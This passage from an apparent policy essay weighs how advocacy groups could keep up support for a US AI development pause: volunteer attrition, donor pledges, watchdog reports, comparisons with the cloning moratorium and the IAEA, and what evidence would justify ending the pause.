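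The timing of union conventions is also awkward. The AFT's July conventions would fall in months 13 and 37. The pause would expire between them unless renewed, so delegates would need to endorse renewal at the first.

The hardest period is likely to be around month 24, when the election is over, the renewal vote is still a year away and, if the pause is working, there has been little alarming news. Unless it recruits replacements, a federation that starts with 1,000 active volunteers and loses 30% a year will have 490 left by then and 343 at the vote. Donors are likely to be most generous in month 1, so the groups should ask for three-year pledges then.

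A watchdog could make month 24 easier by releasing its first major report then. If the report found no violations, that would be good for the law but would give volunteers little reason to act, and someone would have to persuade them that a clean record was a reason to renew.

### The case that continued pressure is unnecessary

A capable regulator might not need a movement behind it. Inspectors can demand records, enter buildings and punish people who lie, which volunteers can't do. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries have reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong political constituency. They think an AI pause needs one because companies and governments have such strong reasons to continue. The comparison supports them, since no large industry was losing money because of the cloning moratorium.

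A treaty body would also need less public pressure to keep working. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries without yearly public campaigns, partly because governments want to know what their rivals are doing. If the United States and China both joined a pause, each would have its own reason to check whether the other was cheating. Advocates would then be less necessary for monitoring, though they might still have to stop either government from withdrawing.

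A pause under American law alone has no such partner, and an agency can't replace the movement at a renewal vote. Federal agencies may not use public money to organize public pressure on Congress. The chemical security inspectors had expertise and the support of the companies they inspected, but still had to stop work when their authority lapsed. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would also end once the new department was fully running, so the movement would have no complete agency to rely on for most of the pause.

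The industry might keep activists alert, as opponents did for the abortion-rights movement. Gage quotes Leading the Future as "committed to a multi-cycle effort" that will continue in 2028. But Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so companies may quietly ask for exemptions instead.

There is also a good argument that pressure should fade if researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe. Most pause groups describe the pause as a way to gain time for safety research, and prolonging it unnecessarily would delay useful technology. An organization that exists to defend a pause has a reason to keep concluding that the pause is necessary, and a watchdog with an endowment could do so for decades.

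Pause groups could guard against this by stating publicly, before they win, what evidence would persuade them to support ending the pause. StopAI would probably reject any condition for ending it, because it wants a permanent ban. An endowed watchdog's founding documents could commit its remaining money to monitoring whatever rules replaced the pause.

Much of the evidence that advanced AI had become safe would come from companies that stood to gain billions from restarting development. People without that financial interest would have to examine the companies' tests, look for omitted failures and explain the results to Congress. This would take far fewer people than a march, but they would need more expertise than most pause groups now have.
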